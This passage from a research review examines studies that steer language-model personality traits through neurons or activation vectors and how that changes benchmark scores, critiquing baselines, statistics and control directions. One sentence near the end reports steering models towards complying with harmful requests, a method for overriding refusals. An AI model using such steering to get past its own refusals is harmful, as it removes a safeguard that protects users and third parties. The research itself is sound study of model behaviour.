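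The validation also covers only some of the models and none of the benchmark tasks. Deng and colleagues validated only the four models in the table, but Chen and colleagues also steered Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 14 billion parameters. The validation questions were about feelings and choices, and even the prompt that Deng and colleagues used when they weren't inducing a personality told the model to imagine that it was a real person and to write from "authentic thoughts and emotions". Maths problems include no such instruction. Deng and colleagues did notice an anxious tone in the neurotic model's benchmark answers, but neither team reports trait scores for benchmark answers. A model that sounds introverted when someone asks about its weekend may show no introversion when it does algebra, even though the software is still changing thousands of its neurons.

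A high trait score also doesn't establish that the selected neurons are the ones that normally produce the trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make the corresponding argument about vectors in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. If adding some vector v₀ has no effect on the output, then v and v + v₀ steer the model identically, so its behaviour can't reveal which of them represents the trait. Their experiments are less convincing than this argument because they treat two vectors as equivalent if the steered outputs get similar ratings. One such pair pointed in partly opposite directions, and the ratings could be similar simply because neither vector had much effect.

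For a study of test scores, it matters more in practice whether changing 20,000 neurons unrelated to personality would lower those scores as much, and trait scores cannot measure that.

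## What steered personality traits do to test scores

Chen and colleagues provide the main evidence on how steered traits affect capability. They tested eight open-weight models on six benchmarks, once without steering and once steered toward each of the ten trait poles. They used Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B to compare model families at similar sizes, and added Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 14 billion parameters to compare sizes within one family.

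They measured the effect of pole p on model m and test d as a difference in accuracy:

ΔAcc(m, p, d) = Acc(m, p, d) − Acc(m, unsteered, d)

An effect of +10 therefore means 10 more correct answers per 100 items. Chen and colleagues print the effects with a percent sign, but by this definition they are percentage points.

### Better at following instructions, worse at puzzles

Across the four models of similar size, steering toward any pole raised the average IFEval score, by between 10.9 and 15.1 points, and lowered the average BBH score. Steering toward low extraversion lowered the BBH average most, by 39.5 points, from 61.8% without steering to about 22%.

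To see whether the four models agreed, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of them whose effect had the same sign as the average effect. On BBH this share was 1.00, so all 40 combinations of model and pole scored below the baseline. On IFEval it was about 0.98, which fits 39 combinations out of 40. On GPQA and MuSR it was about 0.75, hardly better than the average of about 0.69 expected from four effects of similar size with random signs. Chen and colleagues think expert knowledge depends more on the particular model, but the figures would also be expected if steering had no consistent effect on these two tests.

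They then compared the two poles of each trait across models and tests:

| Trait | Average gap (high pole minus low pole) | Average size of the gap, ignoring its sign | Share of gaps with the same sign as the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +11.17 | 11.96 | 90.5% |
| Extraversion | +10.42 | 11.70 | 90.5% |
| Agreeableness | +6.50 | 8.06 | 73.8% |
| Conscientiousness | +5.82 | 6.31 | 88.1% |
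| Neuroticism | −1.86 | 4.00 | 57.1% |

Openness and extraversion had the largest gaps, and models steered toward the high pole of these traits nearly always scored better. For neuroticism, each pole came out ahead about equally often. The percentages in the last column fit 42 comparisons (90.5% is 38 out of 42), but eight models and six tests make 48. Chen and colleagues don't explain the missing six.

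They interpret these results with two theories from psychology. One links openness to exploring ideas and extraversion to pursuing rewards. The other holds that anxiety uses up working memory. They conclude that an induced personality changes how a model processes a task, not just its style.

Parts of this interpretation have good support. The losses on BBH aren't noise, since noise wouldn't push 40 combinations of model and pole in the same direction. General damage to the model can't easily explain a higher score on IFEval. For openness and extraversion, the two poles differed by more than 10 points on average, but they would have scored the same if steering disturbed a model equally whatever the trait.

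### What the two poles have in common

The effects of a trait's two poles can be written as a shared part, s, plus or minus half the gap between them, g:

Δ(high) = s + g/2

Δ(low) = s − g/2

The shared part, s, is the average of the two effects. If introversion lowered a score by 8 points and extraversion lowered it by 2, s would be −5 and g would be +6. Steering towards either end of the trait would lower the score by 5 points on average, and each effect would differ from that average by 3 points.

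On IFEval, most of the gain is common to all ten poles. Their average gains range from 10.9 to 15.1 points, so no two poles differ by more than 4.2 points, and the smallest gain is 72% of the largest. Scores rose about as much for careless personas as for conscientious ones, and about as much for anxious personas as for calm ones, so personality is probably not the main reason for the gains.

On BBH the split is less clear. Low extraversion lowered the average score by 39.5 points and high extraversion also lowered it, so the shared part, s, is negative. But s is the average of the two changes, so a large loss at one pole is enough to make it large. If high extraversion lowered the score by 30 points, most of the loss under low extraversion would be common to both poles. If it lowered the score by only 1 point, s would still be about −20, but nearly all of the loss would be specific to low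 extraversion.

If steering towards either pole of a trait lowers scores, the trait itself could be the cause, rather than a side effect of the steering. A model might reason best with a moderate personality and get worse towards either extreme. However, the theories that Chen and colleagues cite predict instead that one pole helps and the other hurts.

The gap between the poles is better evidence for a trait effect, but it only cancels out disturbance that steering causes equally at both poles. Neuron-based steering raises the activations of a different set of neurons for each pole, and the sets can differ in size, in which layers they occupy and in how strongly the software raises their activations. If steering toward introversion disturbs the model more, some of the resulting loss will remain in the gap and look like an effect of introversion.

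One pole of a trait can also be further from the model's normal behaviour than the other. Bhandari and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a personality questionnaire before and after steering it with vectors, and a judge rated its replies from 1 to 5. Without steering, the model scored 4.2 for agreeableness. Steering towards the high pole raised this by only 0.3, while steering towards the low pole lowered it by 2.9. Neuroticism started at 1.6, so its high pole was further away.

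For four of the five traits, the pole with the worse average score in Chen and colleagues' results also took the model further from its default in these interviews. A model may do worse the further it moves from the manner its developers trained into it. Extraversion is the exception. Llama started at 2.7 and moved further towards the high pole, but the low pole had the worse score, and the gap between the two poles' scores is one of the two largest. Distance from the default can therefore explain only some of the pattern. The two teams also used different steering methods, which limits the comparison.

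The significance tests have a related limitation. For the Qwen2.5 family, Chen and colleagues used paired t-tests to compare steered accuracy with baseline accuracy. If each pair consists of the score for one pole of a trait and the baseline score, a significant result means that steering shifted the score on average, but not that the traits had different effects.

### The same method and model with the opposite result

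Deng and colleagues, who developed the neuron method, had already run a smaller test on Llama 3 8B to check how much steering affected general ability. Most scores fell slightly. Chen and colleagues don't compare their results with these, although both groups used GSM8K and IFEval.

The unsteered model scored 77.9% on GSM8K and 75.8% on IFEval with strict marking. The table shows how much steering toward each pole of a trait changed these scores. It also splits each pair of changes into the part shared by both poles and the gap between them.

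| Trait | GSM8K: high / low pole | Shared part | Gap | IFEval: high / low pole | Shared part | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | −1.1 / −3.2 | −2.2 | +2.1 | −3.7 / −4.7 | −4.2 | +1.0 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.3 / −1.9 | −0.8 | +2.2 | +0.4 / −0.6 | −0.1 | +1.0 |
| Extraversion | −1.2 / −3.4 | −2.3 | +2.2 | −5.2 / −2.2 | −3.7 | −3.0 |
| Neuroticism | −2.4 / −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.9 | −4.7 / −2.6 | −3.7 | −2.1 |
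| Openness | −0.8 / −4.1 | −2.5 | +3.3 | −2.2 / +0.1 | −1.1 | −2.3 |

The GSM8K results partly support Chen and colleagues. The high pole scored above the low pole for every trait except neuroticism, which matches the direction of the average gaps in the larger study. The same is true on CommonsenseQA, the test of everyday knowledge, where high neuroticism caused the largest fall in the experiment, from 76.5% to 69.5%. But the gaps on GSM8K are only 2 or 3 points, not 10. High conscientiousness was the only pole to improve every score, and its replies also contained longer explanations.

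The two studies' IFEval results contradict each other. In Deng and colleagues' study, steering changed scores by −5.2 to +0.4 points. In Chen and colleagues' study, steering toward the best pole raised Llama's score by more than 22 points, from 39.9% to 62.5%, which is still well below the lowest steered score that Deng and colleagues report, 70.6%.

The two studies differ mainly in their baselines. The same unsteered model scored 75.8% on the same test in the earlier study and 39.9% in the later one. Steering in the later study may therefore have restored some of an ability that the model normally has but didn't show in the baseline run. *BIG5-CHAT* had a similar pattern on CommonsenseQA, where opposite persona prompts both raised scores above an unusually low baseline.

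The other IFEval baselines in Chen and colleagues' study also look odd. Qwen2.5 14B scored 41.4%, below the 7B version's 44.6%, although the larger model did better on all five other tests. Something besides ability seems to have lowered these scores.

### Possible causes of the gains and losses

One possible explanation is the way the software presented the requests. Chat models expect markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Without them, a model may keep writing after it has finished its answer, and the extra text can break a word limit or a rule about how the reply should end. A low limit on reply length could also cut off replies before they reach a required minimum. In either case, if steering made replies shorter or tidier, it would raise the score under every pole.

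The two teams may also have counted successes differently. Llama's 39.9% corresponds to 216 of the 541 requests, so Chen and colleagues probably passed a reply only if it obeyed every instruction in the request. Scoring each instruction separately produces higher scores. If Deng and colleagues did that, it could explain some of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain 36 points.

Steering could also change the form of a reply in ways that happen to suit the test. IFEval includes rules about length, punctuation and required words, and a model that writes as a person rather than as an assistant may use fewer headings and introductory phrases. Deng and colleagues' results suggest a limit to this explanation, because the unsteered score was only 5.7 points higher when they marked IFEval with a looser rule that forgives some additions around the answer.

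Chen and colleagues don't report their settings, so they may also have steered their Llama 3 8B much more strongly than Deng and colleagues steered theirs. Stronger steering would help to explain the large losses on BBH but wouldn't by itself explain why the baseline was so low.

It's also possible that steering actually made the models follow instructions more closely. But Ji and colleagues found that role prompts lowered compliance in all eight of their models. Steering toward low conscientiousness would also have to improve compliance, even though psychologists define low conscientiousness partly by a lack of discipline.

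The low BBH scores could reflect worse reasoning or answers that the marking program couldn't use. Many BBH puzzles offer only a few possible answers, so 22% is roughly what a model might get by guessing. It would be surprising if a personality trait reduced four competent models to guessing and had no other effect. The steered models may have stopped following the worked examples in the prompt and given answers in a form that the official script rejected. Chen and colleagues loosened answer extraction for GSM8K but don't mention doing so for BBH. The unsteered Qwen2.5 0.5B scored only 11.7%, which suggests that unusable answers can pull BBH scores below the level of guessing.

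The steering could instead have disrupted the reasoning itself, either through the trait or through the size of the disturbance. The experiment had no condition that steered a similar number of randomly chosen neurons and none that used persona prompts, so the averages can't show which explanation is right. Reading the replies might settle it, and Chen and colleagues have released code and data. A reader could start with puzzles that a model solved without steering and failed as an introvert. If most of the failed replies reach the right answer in an unexpected form, the loss has little to do with reasoning. Rerunning IFEval with a baseline close to 76% would be just as informative, because the gains might disappear.

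### Agreement with human psychology

Based on findings about people, Chen and colleagues expected high openness and high conscientiousness to help, high neuroticism to hurt, and high extraversion to help on tasks that involve pursuing a goal or reward. The direction of the effect matched their prediction in 14 of 19 comparisons. They take this as a sign that personality traits work in a similar way in models and in people.

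The comparisons aren't independent. If low openness and low conscientiousness hurt most scores for any reason, including a larger disturbance, most of the predictions for those traits will come true together. Treating each comparison as a separate coin toss gives only about a 3% chance of 14 or more matches, but that calculation ignores this dependence.

The detailed figures are also inconsistent. Chen and colleagues write that high openness beat low openness on "7/8 benchmarks", but they used only six. They also report 87.5% agreement for conscientiousness, which requires at least eight comparisons, and 57.1% for neuroticism, which requires at least seven. Together, the three traits would need at least 23 comparisons, but the paper reports a total of 19.

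The prediction for extraversion can fit different results, because it isn't obvious which of the six tests involve pursuing a reward. Bhandari and colleagues summarise the human evidence differently, associating better cognitive performance with *lower* extraversion. On that account, the study's largest effect, the collapse in BBH scores under low extraversion, is the opposite of the human pattern.

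Even a perfect match with the human data wouldn't show that models and people share a mechanism. The neurons were identified in models playing characters, so a model could match the data just by imitating people well, for example by doing badly at puzzles when it plays an incurious person.

*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) gives a clearer example of effects that vary by trait. The paper steered personality through features found with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into more interpretable parts. On a test of social skills, steering towards extraversion improved teamwork and expression but worsened tasks that require attention to detail. Steering towards openness improved creativity and adaptability but worsened the handling of responsibilities. A general disruption of the model would be unlikely to produce such different results. However, these tests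 come close to measuring the traits themselves. Better social interaction after steering towards extraversion shows that the steering worked, which is a weaker result than a change in the model's ability to reason.

### Why the routing result isn't a fair comparison

If different personas suit different questions, a system could choose a persona for each question. Chen and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 8B. They used a tenth of each benchmark as test questions and the rest as reference questions, for which they already knew the poles that led to a correct answer. For each test question, the software found the reference question with the most similar wording and recommended every pole that had led to a correct answer to it.

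They counted a success if at least one recommended pole solved the new question, and compared the result with the best fixed setting:

| Test | Successes out of test questions | Routing | Best fixed setting | Unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 23 of 44 | 52.3% | 42.0% | 30.1% |
| MuSR | 59 of 75 | 78.7% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 519 of 1,203 | 43.1% | 36.7% | 36.6% |
| IFEval | 34 of 54 | 63.0% | 62.5% | 39.9% |
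| BBH | 404 of 651 | 62.1% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| GSM8K | 88 of 131 | 67.2% | 72.2% | 72.2% |

This gives routing up to ten attempts at each question and the fixed setting only one. A real user would have to choose one of the recommended personas without knowing which would answer correctly.

The advantage can be large even if the recommendations are worthless. Suppose a model guesses on a test with four options, independently under each of the ten poles, and the reference question has nothing to do with the new one. Under any given pole, the chance of getting both questions right is p², where p is the chance of a correct guess. The routing system succeeds if this happens for at least one pole:

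P(success) = 1 − (1 − p²)¹⁰

With p = 0.25 this comes to about 48%, compared with 25% for any fixed persona. Chen and colleagues report 52% on GPQA, which has four options, but they used only 44 questions, so chance could easily explain the difference from 48%. A model's answers under different poles aren't independent, so the formula doesn't predict the routing scores. Even so, a 52% success rate isn't enough to support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that similar questions benefit from similar personas. The gain that Zheng and colleagues got by picking the best role for each question in hindsight has the same weakness.

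The comparison also uses different sets of questions, with the fixed scores coming from the complete benchmarks and the routing scores from a tenth of each. On IFEval, the gap between the two scores is equivalent to a quarter of one question. A fair test would have the system commit to one persona for each question and compare its score with the unsteered model's on the same questions.

Among the fixed settings, Llama scored best on MuSR, BBH and GSM8K with no steering, and on MMLU-Pro the best of the ten poles gained 0.1 points. Routing scored below the unsteered model on BBH and GSM8K despite its extra attempts. On GPQA, one pole raised the score from 30.1% to 42.0%, which is puzzling because steering a personality trait could not have taught the model graduate-level science. Picking the best of ten poles inflates the gain somewhat, but probably not by 12 points. The steering may have changed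 how the model chose between answer letters, or the baseline may again have been too low.

### Short answers that get worse in both directions

Wu and Henriksson tested steering on written answers, where a persona can affect the content more. They used ten questions from school science and English classes and steered three models towards and away from seven traits, including humour, optimism and sycophancy. GPT-5.2 marked the answers with the original marking guides, and the researchers converted the marks to a scale from 0 to 1.

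In Qwen3 4B, steering towards a trait changed the average mark by 0.172. Steering towards humorous lowered marks the most, but steering towards serious, its opposite, also lowered them, as did steering towards the opposite of every other trait. So the part of the effect shared by both directions was negative here as well. Wu and Henriksson concluded that the vectors often disturb the model rather than change its style in a controlled way.

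Steering made the content of the answers worse, as models made up evidence, contradicted themselves and included their planning notes in the answer. Scores fell much more on questions about literature and argument than on factual science questions, with average changes of 0.261 and 0.070 in Qwen3 4B. A persona has more room to affect an essay on censorship than an answer about how substances cross a cell membrane. Longer answers didn't explain the drop in quality, because length was only weakly related to scores in the two Qwen models.

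The researchers also used the steered models to mark answers, and here steering in opposite directions did have opposite effects, as a real trait effect should. Models steered towards evil or rudeness generally gave lower marks, and models steered towards goodness or optimism gave higher ones. The shifts were at most 0.03 in the Qwen models but reached 0.233 in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Steering changed how lenient the models were, but a stricter marker isn't necessarily better or worse at judging answers.

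### Smaller effects in larger models

Both studies found smaller effects in their largest models. In Wu and Henriksson's experiment, the average change fell from 0.172 in Qwen3 4B to 0.021 in Qwen3 32B. Thirteen of the 14 steered conditions differed significantly from the baseline in the 4B model, and none did in the 32B model. Chen and colleagues found that the effects on BBH and GSM8K in the Qwen2.5 family peaked at 7 billion parameters and were close to noise at 14 billion. They suggest that larger models develop more robust ways of reasoning.

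The rise up to 7 billion parameters has a simpler explanation. These are the family's scores without steering:

| Qwen2.5 model | BBH | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.7% | 14.1% | 19.8% |
| 1.5B | 35.6% | 38.4% | 21.3% |
| 3B | 50.4% | 66.2% | 37.5% |
| 7B | 66.7% | 81.6% | 44.6% |
| 14B | 78.2% | 89.6% | 41.4% |

The smallest model scored only 11.7 on BBH without steering, so its score could fall by at most 11.7 points. Larger models start with higher scores, so their losses in points will tend to be larger even if steering removes the same fraction of every model's score. This can't explain the small effects on the 14-billion-parameter model, which had the highest starting score.

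The effect on IFEval stayed large at 14 billion parameters, so the steering was strong enough to change the 14B model's behaviour. It may still have been weaker than in the smaller models, because Deng and colleagues adjusted the strength for each model, and Chen and colleagues may have done the same. Steering may harm a larger model's reasoning less than the form of its replies, but the evidence comes from one 14B model, and nobody had validated the trait induction on it.

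The comparison between the Qwen3 models has a similar weakness. Wu and Henriksson multiplied every vector by 2 in both models without adjusting for the typical size of each model's activations, so the same multiplier could have steered one model much more strongly than the other. If the steered 32B model was much less humorous or optimistic than the 4B one, that could explain why its answers changed less. A fair test of model size would set the steering strength so that both models expressed the trait equally, and then compare their scores.

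The average may also hide some changes in the larger model. Its marks changed by 0.105 on English questions and 0.010 on science questions but only 0.021 overall, probably because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. Some of those gains and losses will be noise, because the model answered each question only ten times per condition.

Size doesn't reduce the effect of persona prompts in the same way. The low-extraversion prompt in *BIG5-CHAT* lowered Llama 3 70B's GSM8K score by 47 points and the 8B version's by less than 8. Larger models tend to follow instructions better, and that may include an instruction to be someone who gives poor answers. Steering involves no instruction, so its effects may well change differently with size.

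### Checks on other steered models

Other teams have tested steered models mainly to check that steering hadn't damaged them. Bhandari and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B two multiple-choice tests while steering it toward each of the ten poles. On MMLU, its score changed by −2.2 to +0.5 points from a baseline of 69.3%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions, it changed by −6 to +2 points from a baseline of 84%. The team concluded that steering preserves the model's abilities.

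The ARC results are weaker than they look. Every score is an even whole number of percentage points, as it would be with 50 questions, although Bhandari and colleagues report using 500. With 50 questions, a 6-point fall would mean only three more wrong answers. They also ran these tests at a steering strength of 4, the lowest in the 4 to 12 range they used across their models, so stronger steering might lower scores more.

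The effects of individual traits don't match Chen and colleagues' results well either. Low openness did cause the largest loss on MMLU, but the model scored lower with high extraversion than with low extraversion on both tests, and slightly higher with low agreeableness than with no steering. These differences are small enough to be noise, and they don't support the idea that introversion in particular makes a model worse at reasoning.

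*Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026), which also steers traits through internal features, describes an inherent trade-off between expressing a personality and modelling language well. *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation* compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering, and found that fine-tuning matched the intended traits best but lowered task performance. But a LessWrong post, *persona cartography charting language model personality*, describes ten fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one for each pole of each trait, that expressed the intended traits with little or no loss on tests including MMLU and GSM8K. The loss in other experiments therefore probably depends on how the researchers induced the trait.

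Steering can also target personas closer to reasoning than the Big Five. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, built vectors for eight problem-solving roles, such as a planner, a verifier and an "arbiter" who commits to an answer. They looked for roles whose strength in a particular paragraph predicted whether the final answer was right. Then they steered towards the helpful roles and away from the harmful ones, paragraph by paragraph, on 504 MMLU-Pro questions that they hadn't used to find the pattern.

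| Model | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 63.3% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 62.3% | 64.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 44.4% | 48.8% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53.0% | 38.5% |

Three models improved, by about 4, 11 and 22 questions, while Phi-4-reasoning got about 73 more questions wrong. Herrmann and colleagues report no significance tests and advise caution about the smaller gains. They had chosen the layer and strength for each model using a different set of personas, and those settings may have suited Phi badly.

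The limit on reply length may have affected all four results. The software cut replies off at 3,072 tokens, which is short for models trained to reason at length. Phi-4-reasoning, which has such training, had a baseline 10 points below that of Qwen2.5 14B, which doesn't. In one of the paper's examples, steering towards the arbiter made a model stop reasoning once it had settled on a solution. Steering that shortens replies will raise a model's score by letting it finish more answers within the limit, even if its reasoning is no better, and steering that lengthens replies will lower the score. Counting the unfinished replies with and without steering would show how much of each change came from the limit.

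## How to tell a trait's effect from the disturbance caused by steering

Steering can change a test score for reasons unrelated to the intended trait. It gives later layers activations unlike those that occurred in training, which can impair the model's processing in general. It can also make one answer letter more likely regardless of the question, or change other traits along with the intended one.

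Steering may already have done some general damage at the strength that brings out a trait most clearly. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including the Big Five traits, at strengths from 1 to 20. As the strength increased, the intended behaviour grew stronger and then faded, but coherence and relevance fell from the start. Across all trials, GPT-4.1 rated the steered replies 49 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 for replies to persona prompts.

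### Two ways to induce the same trait

If a trait itself affects reasoning, two methods that induce it equally well should change a test score by similar amounts. *DPN-LE* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026; not the Zheng group that tested 162 roles) provides data for this comparison, though the data were collected for another purpose. Zheng, Yang and colleagues applied NPTI to Llama 3 8B at the strength Deng and colleagues had used, then tried their own method, also called DPN-LE. Their method keeps only neurons whose average activation differs greatly between the trait's two poles, which leaves about 700 neurons per pole, compared with about 22,000 for NPTI. The unsteered model scored 75.4% on GSM8K, and the table shows the change from that score in percentage points.

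| Trait | NPTI: high / low pole | DPN-LE: high / low pole |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −17.6 / −66.0 | −15.6 / −5.0 |
| Conscientiousness | −5.2 / −29.3 | −5.4 / −1.7 |
| Extraversion | −14.6 / −60.3 | −6.0 / −13.2 |
| Agreeableness | −15.1 / −33.2 | −5.8 / +1.1 |
| Neuroticism | −27.6 / −15.1 | −18.8 / −7.0 |

With NPTI, the low pole did worse than the high pole for every trait except neuroticism, as in the earlier NPTI experiments. With the smaller sets of neurons, the order reverses for openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness. Low openness lowered performance by 66 points with NPTI and by 5 with the smaller set, although the two methods had almost the same trait score for openness (8.50 and 8.58 out of 10). That score combines both poles, so the smaller set may have induced low openness less strongly, but that is unlikely to explain a thirteenfold difference. Most of the 66-point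 drop probably has little to do with openness. Low extraversion and high neuroticism did worse than their opposites under both methods, which makes them better candidates for a real trait effect.

The number of neurons changed can't explain the gaps between NPTI's poles. Steering towards either pole of openness changes the same 60,000 or so neurons, about 13% of the model's feed-forward neurons, because the software raises one set and caps the other. Deng and colleagues give a figure of 20,000 for each trait, but this seems to be per pole. The two directions differ in which set the software raises, so the gaps could still come from a stronger push in one direction.

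The size of the losses is also hard to explain. Deng and colleagues used the same model, method and strength, and their steering never lowered the GSM8K score by more than 4.1 points. In the newer experiment, the model steered towards low openness scored only 9% on school maths. It hadn't broken down completely, because it still answered 55% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, down from 66%. Small disturbances may add up over a long solution, or the steered model may have skipped its working or put its answers in a form that the marker missed.

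### What the standard controls hold fixed

A matched control repeats the steering with a direction that has no intended connection to the trait. The simplest is a random direction, rescaled to the length of the trait vector and applied at the same layer and strength. But vectors of equal length may disturb the model by different amounts. In a space of several thousand dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular direction the model uses, so later layers may hardly respond to it.

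A control direction made by shuffling labels preserves more of the trait vector's properties. The researcher takes the pairs of texts that produced the trait vector, randomly swaps the high and low members of about half the pairs, then averages again and rescales the result. Because this direction comes from the same texts and procedure, it also reflects the texts' variation in topic and wording. The swaps are meant to remove the consistent difference between the high and low texts, but some of it remains.

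Another control matches the disruption instead of the length. The researcher runs prompts that are unrelated to the trait and measures how far steering shifts the probabilities of the next token, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ p(t) · log( p(t) / q(t) )

Here p(t) is the probability of token t without steering, q(t) is its probability with steering, and the sum runs over all tokens. D is zero if steering changes nothing. The researcher then adjusts the strength of a random direction until its D equals that of the trait vector. This answers the main objection to matching by length, but only for the prompts used to measure D. For example, two directions with the same D on small talk might have very different effects on long division.

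### Learned directions against all three controls

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used all of these controls on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The learned directions were differences of averages for seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal. Raj measured the probability a model gave to the answer showing the behaviour rather than to its opposite. The learned directions moved this probability the intended way by an average of 0.124 over 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength. Raj then tried 20 control directions of each type for every combination.

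| Control | Average gain | Combinations where the learned direction beat the controls' 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | 0.001 | 105 of 109 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 79 of 109 |
| Random, equal disruption | 0.003 | 92 of 109 |

The near-zero averages are weaker evidence than they seem. A random direction is as likely to point away from a behaviour as towards it, so gains and losses largely cancel, and the same goes for shuffled labels. The last column is better evidence, because it compares the learned direction with nearly the best of 20 controls. By that standard, most of the learned directions had an effect that a generic disturbance doesn't produce.

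Harm to a test score doesn't cancel in this way, because a steering vector that disrupts arithmetic lowers the maths score whichever way it points. Raj ran the controls only on the target behaviours, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the learned directions harmed capability more than random ones did.

Raj chose steering strengths that kept losses on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests within 3 points. At those strengths, GSM8K scores still fell by 10.2 points on average, although each condition had only 64 questions and only 14 of the 56 conditions showed a statistically clear fall. Steering that was stronger relative to the model's usual activations tended to cause larger losses. This pattern would result either from general disturbance or from a behaviour that interferes with maths and increases with steering strength.

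### What survives when the labels are shuffled

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared a learned vector, meant to stop Qwen3-14B from going along with users who are wrong, with 960 control directions, all scaled to cause the same disruption on neutral prompts. The learned vector shifted the model's preference between two answers by 4.23. They also calculated the cosine between each control and the learned vector, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular and −1 for opposite.

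| Control directions | 95th percentile of effect | Beat the learned vector | Cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random, within the activations' eight main dimensions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The random directions didn't average out to zero here, but had a mean effect of 1.12, or 26.5% of the learned vector's. Perhaps the model already tended to agree with the user, and almost any disturbance weakened that tendency. A disturbance would also mostly lower a high maths score, so this result is closer to a capability test than Raj's averages are.

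The shuffled directions did well because many of them resembled the learned vector. Swapping half the pairs cancels most of the difference between the poles, but it cancels everything else in the average too. Rescaling the short vector that remains to full strength brings the surviving part of the difference back. Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the cosines is roughly

A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(|dᵢ|)

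where dᵢ is the difference in activations for pair i, u is the learned direction with length one, and rms is the root mean square over pairs. The number of pairs doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more of them doesn't help. A was 0.61 for this vector, and the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.58.

All four shuffled directions that beat the learned vector were nearly copies of it, with cosines above 0.80. Because of them, the vector failed the comparison with shuffled labels at the team's preset threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.016), though it would have passed at the more usual 0.05. The same overlap may explain why shuffled labels were the hardest control to beat in Raj's experiment.

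Beating random directions is also weak evidence that a vector is specific to its trait. In a test of one behaviour at one layer of one model, control vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 to the learned vector had 73% of its effect, and those at about 0.5 had 85%. If personality vectors behave similarly, a vector for "terse" that is only loosely aligned with the one for "introverted" could produce most of the introversion score, and it would also beat every random direction.

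Luo and colleagues also found that a vector can have a specific effect other than the intended one. They tested two models, with two ways of scoring each, on questions where the user was wrong and on matching questions where the user was right. In all four comparisons, the vectors made the models better at resisting users who were wrong. In three of them, the vectors also made the models perform worse when the user was right, which suggests that the vectors had made them contrary rather than truthful. Detecting this required a test on which truthfulness and contrariness lead to different answers, since a comparison with random directions would not have revealed it.

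A vector that switches a model from English to French fully passed the comparison with controls in both models the team tried, which shows that passing is possible. When a vector fails the comparison, the team also recommends testing directions with a known degree of alignment to find out how large an effect the comparison could have detected.

### Random vectors that do as well as chosen ones

Random directions sometimes match the chosen ones. In *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026) steered three models that read chest X-rays. Each model had to say whether the patient had pneumonia in each of 624 images. They built one vector from statements about the presence and absence of pneumonia, another from images with and without it, and a third from generic "yes" and "no" replies that didn't mention the disease.

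The pneumonia vector raised MedGemma's F1 score from 0.58 to 0.87, but the generic "yes" vector raised it just as much. (F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of positive calls that are correct.) When the researchers chose a suitable cut-off between yes and no for each condition, MedGemma scored 0.89 without steering and between 0.89 and 0.90 with it. The model could already tell the images apart, and the vectors had mostly made it more likely to answer yes.

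Farina and colleagues also tested 20 random vectors for each condition, at the same layer and strength as the chosen vectors. In CheXOne, another of the models, all three chosen vectors gave results within or near the range of the random ones. Two of the three chosen vectors in MedGemma did too.

The exception was NV-Reason, whose F1 after choosing cut-offs rose from 0.77 to 0.86 with the pneumonia text and 0.87 with the images. Steering may have helped the model recognise the disease. But a model that calls every image pneumonia also scores 0.77, so the unsteered model may simply have had a bad cut-off, which the researchers picked using only 100 images. The comparison with random vectors can't distinguish these explanations, because it used scores from before the researchers adjusted the cut-off.

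Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, report a result that sounds worse for steering. Random directions were competitive with learned ones on six of their eleven tasks, including step-by-step maths and translation. However, this was true only when the strength of the push varied with the context:

h′ = h + (c · h + b) d

Here d is the direction, and c and b are numbers that the researchers trained separately for each layer on ten examples of the desired output. The strength changes from token to token, so even if d is random, training can encode what the task requires in the pattern of strengths.

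With a fixed strength, random directions succeeded on average 23% to 36% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 51% to 74% for learned directions. Most personality steering uses a fixed strength, so this is the relevant comparison for it. But the varying-strength result shows that successful steering doesn't prove that the direction represents the intended concept.

Hsu and colleagues also compared the side effects of learned and random directions, which Raj did not. When they steered towards step-by-step maths, learned directions harmed the other tasks less than random ones. When they steered towards refusing toxic requests or complying with harmful ones, whether learned directions did less harm depended on the model.

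### Steering towards a letter instead of a meaning

On a multiple-choice test, a preference for one answer letter can have the same effect as MedGemma's readiness to say "yes". In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) test for this by building a steering vector from questions with one assignment of letters to answers, then reassigning the letters while keeping the vector fixed.

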